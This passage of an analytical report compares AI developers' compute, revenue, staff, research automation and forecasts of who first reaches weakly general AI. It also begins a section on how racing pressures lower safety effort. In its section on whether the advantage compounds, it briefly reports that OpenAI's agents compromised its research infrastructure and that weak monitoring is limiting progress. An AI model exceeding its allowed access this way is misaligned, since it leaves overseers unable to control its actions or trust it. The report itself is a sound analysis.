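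Anthropic's figure is less certain because it rests mainly on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. But Amazon has built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that this campus alone held 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

Together the five developers used about six million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* also puts frontier labs' share below half. For now, a leading developer can increase its compute faster than chip production grows by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leaders use most of the supply, one can do this only by taking share from the others.

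### Customers, research and safety work

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, while Anthropic leaned further towards research. According to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year. It spent $4.1 billion on training models, equal to about 60% of the cloud bill. If its chips were divided in the same proportion, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of the year, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. OpenAI's lead would then be about 20% in research compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

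Serving customers leaves fewer chips for research, but the revenue pays for more chips later. A company that used all its chips for research would soon depend entirely on investors for money.

In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than for the final training runs of its models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Companies therefore use much of their compute to learn which methods work, and researchers with good judgement about which experiments to run can greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

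Safety research also comes out of the research share. The published estimates give no separate figure for safety research, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a company that doubles its compute also doubles its safety work.

### Why more compute brings smaller gains

A language model's pretraining loss falls predictably as its developer uses more compute, but at a slowing rate. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for loss to more than 400 training runs. Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. If a developer balances model size and the amount of training text well, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute.

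Under this formula, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. After that, a second drop of the same size requires multiplying compute by about 36. If OpenAI had put its whole 46% compute advantage over Anthropic into one training run, it would have removed only about 6% of the loss above the floor.

Smaller reductions in loss can still make models much more useful. In OpenAI's loss record, a drop of about 0.11 separates useful coding from breakthrough mathematics. A small advantage in compute can therefore matter a lot if it is enough for a model to gain a valuable ability.

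An advantage in compute also looks modest when converted into time. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a follower could reach the leader's current level in a little over three months if the leader had 46% more compute, and in under two months if it had 20% more, assuming the follower could find the money and the chips.

OpenAI's history shows that compute and capability can be only loosely linked. Its compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but its pretraining loss barely changed. Much of the new compute went to serving customers and to later stages of training. The later training did improve OpenAI's models, but the added compute did not stop Anthropic from catching up.

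Meta had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost certainly far more than Moonshot, but in October 2026 Meta's best model scored below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. Followers can use less compute because the leader has already run the failed experiments. A rival's model shows them what is possible, and a published paper or downloadable weights may show them how to do it.

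Compute seems to determine which companies can compete at the frontier. The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were also the three with the best models a year later, although their ranking by model quality differed from their ranking by compute.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: rented chips and borrowed time

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies and pay with revenue and investors' money.

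Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very fast. OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and was about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). According to Parekh, OpenAI was heading for about $70 billion in late November.

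The two companies count revenue differently. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI has told investors Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI has counted only its own share of sales made through Microsoft. The difference probably doesn't change the ranking. In 2025 the cloud companies' cut was 8% of Anthropic's revenue. If that percentage has stayed the same, subtracting the cut would lower Anthropic's October run rate to about $75 billion, still above OpenAI's.

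Anthropic's compute costs have risen faster than its sales. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $17 billion and returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) adds that the $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than the same chips under a multi-year contract.

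In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described Anthropic as a disciplined spender and OpenAI as a ferocious one, which was weakening investors' appetite for OpenAI's shares. Compute was already so scarce that companies could not buy enough to meet demand. Anthropic's sales then rose sharply, and it had to find chips at short notice, including from SpaceX and CoreWeave, apparently because it had ordered too little. OpenAI's earlier spending may have looked better by the autumn, because long contracts secure chips at a known price.

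Anthropic has since narrowed the gap. Its compute bill was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because part of Anthropic's bill was for expensive short-term capacity, while Trainium chips and TPUs may give it more compute per dollar than Nvidia's chips.

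Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, and Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion of its total by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. If compute spending stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need an average of about $180 billion in revenue a year, more than twice its October rate. It would easily reach that at recent growth rates. If growth stalled, it would still be bound by the contracts and would have to raise more money or cut other spending.

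Investors have kept funding AI companies so far. Anthropic went public in November in the largest listing on record, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarizes an August case study of Anthropic in which financing seemed unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX: owned chips

Google has the strongest position in hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated earlier in 2026 that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost four million of those came from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

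Google DeepMind used less than a third of the computing power Google owned. The rest served Google's other products and its cloud customers. Google could in principle move chips from those customers to its own researchers, but it would lose revenue and break contracts. It has instead rented large numbers of chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's.

Cash flow is a second advantage. Google can fund its research from businesses that were profitable long before the current boom, so a bad quarter for Gemini does not threaten the next training run. But this advantage is shrinking. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $156 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course to spend $770 billion in the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined spending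 on these projects would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the five together would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

Meta also pays for its chips out of an established business. The share used for frontier research is uncertain, because the company also uses AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show users.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, but SpaceX's models are not among the best. The company now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Owning chips matters less when companies with popular models can rent them from companies with weaker models.

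### Chinese developers and US chip controls

Chinese developers face a shortage of advanced AI chips that money alone can't fix. The US restricts exports of the best ones to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make comparable chips in large numbers.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured the shortage at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blurred colours of moving fans showed which buildings were running. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

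That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, so the true share could be between 3% and 12%. Only two other Chinese sites in their search seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger has plenty of electricity for its size. It uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and provides about half as much compute per megawatt as a typical fleet of Nvidia chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) calculated in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that China as a whole has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for all purposes, compared with 56 in the US. The US lead in buildings and power is therefore less than two and a half to one, much smaller than the gap in chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much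 compute as Nvidia.

China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close that gap soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Huawei has very little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

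Chinese companies have also been able to get compute by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, because export rules applied more clearly to shipments of chips than to their use over the internet. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

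The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Operators can't stay below it by splitting the work among sites that function as one.

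Data centres that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or could face restrictions on future purchases. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption that it would refuse sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. How much the new rule limits Chinese developers will depend on how many licences BIS grants and on whether exporters find out who is using the chips.

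It is too early to see any effect in the models. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the rule existed, so the model's three-month lag is weak evidence of how Moonshot would do without foreign chips. If the rule works, the lag should begin to grow during 2027. A lag that stays at three or four months would suggest that better methods, distillation or Huawei's chips can replace much of the lost compute.

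### Researchers

Developers' staff counts are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that its count for Google covers the main AI division, whereas its count for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work elsewhere in the company. Neither count shows how many people do research.

Dividing a company's revenue by its revenue per employee gives a rough estimate of its staff. In May 2026, revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $27 billion by the end of March, which implies a staff of about 2,000 or somewhat more. OpenAI's was between $21 billion and $40 billion, which implies 3,000 to 6,000. Press reports suggest that Anthropic's staff has been tripling each year, while OpenAI's has been growing about 1.7-fold. Anthropic therefore caught up with a company that was probably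 about twice its size.

Anthropic has also been good at keeping people. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers from public profiles, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures predate the largest pay offers and the rapid growth of 2026, so they may no longer hold. According to Reuters, Anthropic's growth had demoralized some of OpenAI's staff by June 2026.

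The most sought-after researchers earned as much as top athletes in 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. It then made Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, the division's chief scientist. A year earlier, Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

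These sums make more sense when compared with the companies' compute bills. A researcher whose ideas made OpenAI's $50 billion of compute 1% more effective would add $500 million of value in a year.

The founding of Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers changing the race by leaving a company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT before he and several colleagues left OpenAI and built its strongest rival. Researchers know what works and, perhaps more importantly, what doesn't, so a few dozen of them can take most of a company's lead with them when they leave.

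Meta's hiring is a weaker case. By October 2026 its Muse Wonder was nearly level with Anthropic's best model on GDPval-AA, much better than Meta's position in 2025, but it was still behind on broader tests. Meta was also buying chips at the time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new staff. Its experience suggests that a company with plenty of money can move back towards the front in about a year by hiring, though nothing yet shows that hiring can put it in first place.

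### AI that does research

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of the work that once required more researchers. A company can expand its research by running more agents, so chips as well as people limit how much research it can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives the most detailed account. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. OpenAI added up the running time of its agents, including those started by other agents, and counted every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. One person could reach that by running four agents at once for about six hours.

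OpenAI's figure counts the time agents spend working, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as three days of research output, but OpenAI did not measure output. The figure also leaves out some agent use and counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

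Other measures in the same article measure research output more directly. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them, including harder ones. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. However, OpenAI's compute also grew substantially over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

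The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, up from about $150 in early July, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over a working year, $600 a day comes to about $150,000, as much as another salary. Willison (2026) guessed that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had the model's help for over a month before anyone outside the company did.

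Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains similar data. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by about four, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

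In one experiment, Anthropic compared people and AI agents on the problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between these scores. A team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of compute, or less than $23 an hour.

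That result is striking, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Agents do best when somebody has already decided what counts as success. Another example is Anthropic's speed test, in which a model tries to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

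### Whether the advantage compounds

A better model speeds up its developer's research, which produces the next model sooner. Some people fear, and others hope, that the company in front could use this loop to widen its lead.

The loop can widen a leader's advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in months. If two companies go through the same stages two months apart, the follower gets each speed-up two months after the leader and so stays two months behind. At the trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a two-month lead equals about five points. If research went twice as fast, it would equal almost ten.

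The lead would grow in months as well only if the leader got more out of AI than its follower does at the same stage. The leader might have more chips to run agents on, or keep its best model to itself for longer. Rivals can buy access to any model that a company sells, so a developer's advantage is the gap between its internal model and the best one on the market. At OpenAI and Anthropic that gap was two to three months in late 2026. Chips matter more as agents improve, because running agents takes hardware that could otherwise serve customers or train models. This should favour Google and make US chip controls more damaging to Chinese developers than when research depended mostly on people.

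People are still the main bottleneck. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. The work that agents don't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go (Amdahl's law). If agents make 80% of a research project ten times faster and leave the other 20% unchanged, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if agents did their 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster.

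The share of work that needs people may keep shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. This shows improvement in the kind of work that agents have been worst at, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly.

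Compute also limits how much agents can speed up research. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, agents that do everything else instantly would only double its speed. Anthropic says progress could also stall if returns to scale diminish, or if chip factories and power grids hold it back, but thinks this unlikely because none of its measures of progress has flattened yet.

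Developers also need to be able to trust their agents. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. OpenAI faced this constraint in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted Astra further because the model might have critical hacking abilities.

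In the training that OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after the August restrictions. Compute for other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total use fell by about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on OpenAI's most capable model, but its researchers quickly moved most of the freed compute to other models.

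## Estimating which company will be first

A company with a lead of a few weeks is only slightly more likely than its closest rival to reach the next milestone first, because one failed training run or one good idea can move an arrival date by months. A lead matters less when the arrival dates are more uncertain.

### From a lead to a probability

Suppose company A is on course to reach a milestone three months before company B. Each company's actual arrival date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around its expected date, with a standard deviation of six months, and the two dates are independent. The gap between the dates then also follows a normal distribution, with an average of three months and a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 months. B is first if the gap is below zero, which is 0.35 standard deviations below the average. The chance of that is 36%, so A is first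 about 64% of the time. If each company's standard deviation is three months, A is first about 76% of the time.

In general, the probability that the leading company is first is Φ(d / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)), where d is the lead, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two companies' dates, and ρ is the correlation between the dates. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations from the mean. The table applies this formula to several cases, but the rows with two rivals need a similar, longer calculation.

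| Lead over each rival | Standard deviation of each date | Correlation | Rivals | Chance that the leader is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.75 | 1 | 76% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0 | 2 | 48% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.75 | 2 | 63% |
| 5 weeks | 6 months | 0 | 1 | 55% |
| 5 weeks | 6 months | 0.75 | 1 | 61% |

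Adding a third company that is also three months behind lowers the leader's chance of being first from 64% to 48% and gives each follower a 26% chance. The leader is still the most likely to be first, but there is a 52% chance that one of the followers beats it.

The leading company is more likely to finish first if the companies' timelines are correlated. The companies read the same research and depend on many of the same chip suppliers, and a milestone that is harder than expected is harder for all of them. Shared surprises move every company's date together and leave the order unchanged, so a follower's chance of overtaking comes only from the uncertainty specific to each company.

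This distinction matters when using Metaculus' forecast for weakly general AI. In July 2026, the middle half of that forecast spanned about 37 months, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 months if the forecast is a bell curve. If all of that uncertainty were specific to each company, a company with a three-month lead would have only a 53% chance of beating a given rival. But most of the uncertainty is about when any company will get there, or when anyone will run the tests, so the actual chance is higher.

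At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's public models were at most about five weeks ahead of OpenAI's. Under the assumptions in the table, that lead gives Anthropic a 55–61% chance of reaching the next milestone before OpenAI.

The calculation assumes that a follower can overtake as easily as it can keep up, which may be wrong for some companies. Moonshot's best model was about three months behind, so the table's first row would give Moonshot a 36% chance of beating the leader. That is too high if Moonshot's progress depends partly on learning from the leader's models.

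### Forecasts and markets

Metaculus has a question on this, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). In 2025, forecasters favoured Google and put OpenAI second. By mid-2026, they had moved Anthropic into second place.

*Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a market on Manifold, words the question differently. The winner is the first organization to publicly reveal an AI that can do at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 and paid up to the median salary. The AI must do each job as well as a human professional, but it doesn't need a body. If nobody has managed this by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress.

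| Forecast | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 61 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 61 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 78 |
| Manifold, spring 2025 | 20% | 31% | 16% | 51 |
| Manifold, late 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 60 |

Traders favoured Google to "develop" AGI and OpenAI to "reveal" it. They may have thought OpenAI would be quicker to publicize a breakthrough. The difference could also be noise, because so few people took part. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported around the end of 2025 that Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop AGI first in two other Manifold markets.

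Most of the remaining probability went to other companies. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would be part of a government project.

These forecasts are weak evidence about weakly general AI. They concern a much harder milestone, which Metaculus forecasters in July 2026 expected around November 2030. A small lead today is little help in predicting which company will be first four years from now. If each company's own uncertainty over that period is 12 months, a company with a five-week lead has a 53% chance of beating a given rival. People who favour Google are probably counting on its chips and cash flow, which matter more over four years than over four months.

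Few people have forecast on the Metaculus question, and they have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date. By late July 2026, only 98 people had forecast who will develop the first general AI, while about 1,900 have forecast when it will appear. The question closes at the end of 2075, so some forecasters may never learn whether they were right. One of Metaculus' scores uses a snapshot of the forecasts on a set day, which for this question was 11 August 2025, four days after it opened. None of the three companies' shares moved by more than 0.6 points between the two readings from 2025.

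Individual forecasters reacted faster. According to FutureSearch, during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who publish forecasts of AI progress, moved their predicted dates for AGI later, then in early 2026 moved them earlier because of Anthropic's rapid progress. Anthropic's share on Metaculus eventually rose by almost nine points, but the mid-2026 reading predates the autumn's major launches.

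The Manifold market did worse. Anthropic's probability of being first fell from 16% to 12% during 2025, even though its revenue run rate grew ninefold. One trader who bet against OpenAI that year noticed something the market price didn't reflect, complaining that people favoured OpenAI for no reason while Anthropic was poaching its staff.

Two narrower contests give some idea of how such forecasts turn out. In spring 2026, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September, so the favourite appears to have won. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, the crowd's final forecast put OpenAI at 29% and "another organization" at 28%, and another organization won. Two results are too few to show whether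 the percentages were accurate, but the second is a reason not to consider only the famous companies.

### What counts as being first

Which company is first can depend on whether "first" means first to build or first to announce. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had internal models two to three months ahead of their products, a gap longer than either company's lead over the other. If Anthropic built a qualifying system in January and released it in April, while OpenAI built one in February and released it in March, Anthropic would be first to build but OpenAI would be first to announce.

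Some models never reach the public. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

At one extreme, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a contract that pays out if any company officially states that it has achieved AGI. The company doesn't have to pass any test, but saying "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough. Traders put the chance of such a statement before 2029 at 64%.

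OpenAI's Greg Brockman probably did not meet that standard with his remarks about AGI at the Astra launch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not meet it either when he posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, because he did not say which company had achieved it. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

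At the other extreme, only insiders would know that a company had reached the milestone unless the company said so. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The rule that a single system must pass all four tests also affects which company will be first. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, had credited OpenAI models with passing three of the four tests for weakly general AI: GPT-4.5 for the conversation test, GPT-3 for the pronoun test and GPT-4 for the SAT. The rule forbids combining these results, which would have left OpenAI needing only the Atari game. The credit to GPT-3 also looks wrong, because even GPT-4 fell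 just short on the pronoun test.

Added software makes it harder to define the system being tested. NVIDIA achieved a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5 a month before Astra's release, but the score depended on NVIDIA's own agent software. The creator of the Manifold market on ARC-AGI-3 was inclined not to count such outside software. The market also relied on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, so a result on the public games would not have been enough.

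A model can now write the added software itself. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on 21 September 2026. Kenny, a blogger, had spent months building a harness by hand for earlier models, but those models struggled. Astra built its own harness, whose code Kenny neither wrote nor read, and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns.

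The run suggests that Astra could explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, although NetHack is turn-based and so does not test reflexes. Astra also had access to NetHack's source code, and its harness included helper programs for tedious parts of the game. The case for counting a route-planning helper as the model's own work would be stronger if the model wrote it during the Atari test than if a person had written it, but the Metaculus terms do not settle this.

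Kenny's run also raises the question of who gets credit when an outsider tests a company's model. Metaculus does not have to decide this for weakly general AI, because its question is about the date, not the winner. Manifold's market on human-level AGI credits whichever partner led the core research. By that standard, OpenAI would get credit for Kenny's result, and Anthropic would probably get credit for NVIDIA's. This seems the fairest rule for comparing developers, since the results depend mostly on the model.

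### The most likely winners

No company has formally reached weakly general AI. OpenAI has the best claim to having reached it in substance, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, because of how well that model learned unfamiliar games.

OpenAI is also the most likely to get the formal credit, followed by Anthropic and then Google. Their best models all seem capable enough, so the result depends mainly on which one somebody, quite possibly an outsider, puts through the tests. Astra's record on games makes it the obvious choice. Anthropic's models are at least as strong overall, and NVIDIA's result shows that Claude can do well at games with the right software. There is less public evidence about how well Google's latest model plays them.

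A documented run through all 24 rooms by Claude or Gemini would change this order. A ruling that the game must not pause while the model thinks would also change it, by favouring whichever company has the fastest capable model. If Metaculus decided that a model already on the market qualified, Astra would probably get the credit, unless the evidence showed that an earlier model had the same abilities.

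The three companies are much more evenly matched for a stronger milestone, such as AI that can do almost any remote job. Commentators disagree about who the main contenders are. On 26 November 2026, Parekh described a race between two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also saw two contenders but thought OpenAI was in financial trouble, which apparently leaves Anthropic and Google.

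A reasonable estimate is about 30% for Anthropic, 25% each for OpenAI and Google, and 20% for everyone else, including Meta, SpaceX, the Chinese developers and governments. Anthropic has slightly better models and fast-growing revenue. OpenAI has improved its pretraining very quickly since early 2026, and had the most compute at the end of 2025. Google owns far more chips than it uses for its own AI research. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the companies with the best models today have the advantage. If it takes until 2030 or later, Google's resources should matter more and may make it the favourite. A test that requires a robot would also help Google, which already develops models for robots.

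To be a clear favourite, a company would need a much longer lead than any has now. If each company's arrival date is independently uncertain by six months, the leader would need a six-month lead for a 76% chance of beating a single rival. Leads of that size have been rare. Epoch AI found the longest lead on its capability index was GPT-4's, which began in 2023.

Several developments could change the order. Google could publish pretraining losses showing unexpectedly fast progress, or move a large block of chips from cloud customers to its own researchers. OpenAI could fail to raise the money for its compute contracts. The most important evidence would be a gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that, measured in months, kept growing over several launches, because that would suggest that AI-assisted research was helping the leader more than its rivals.

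## Why racing for a prize lowers safety effort

A developer has a reason to cut safety work if that work would delay it and it would benefit from reaching weakly general AI before its rivals. The prize is what a company gains by getting there first, beyond what it would gain by getting there at the same time as its rivals. When the prize is larger, a company risks losing more with each week it spends on testing, because a rival could use that week to get ahead.

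### What being first pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the usual business reasons for wanting to be first. A company that keeps its methods secret can sell a better product for a while, and customers who build their work around it find it costly to switch. The company can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals.

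Coming second also has advantages, because a follower can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed what would happen if being first in AI were advantageous, but did not claim that it is.

Arriving early won OpenAI a huge audience but did not secure the business customers who pay the most. ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users in July 2026, less than four years after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Yet by October, Anthropic, which entered the market later, probably had more revenue than OpenAI.

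A short lead may be worth less in sales than talk of a race suggests. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October, or roughly $7.8 billion every five weeks. If having the best model raised sales by 10% for five weeks, it would bring in an extra $780 million. That would pay for a lot of safety research, but it is only about 2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in a year.

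The effect on a company's valuation could be much larger. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February. The round closed at $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A launch that raised that valuation by 1% would be worth $8.5 billion to shareholders, about eleven times the extra sales in the example above. A higher valuation also lets a company raise more money for chips and researchers while giving up less of its ownership.

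Being first helps less with recruiting. In 2025, more engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, although OpenAI had released its chatbot earlier and had a bigger business. Researchers may want to work with the best models, but they evidently care about other things too.

Some of the largest investors have hedged against the outcome of the race. Amazon and Microsoft each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as GeekWire pointed out in February, so if one company overtakes the other, these investors lose less than the staff of the company that falls behind.

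### Contracts tied to AGI

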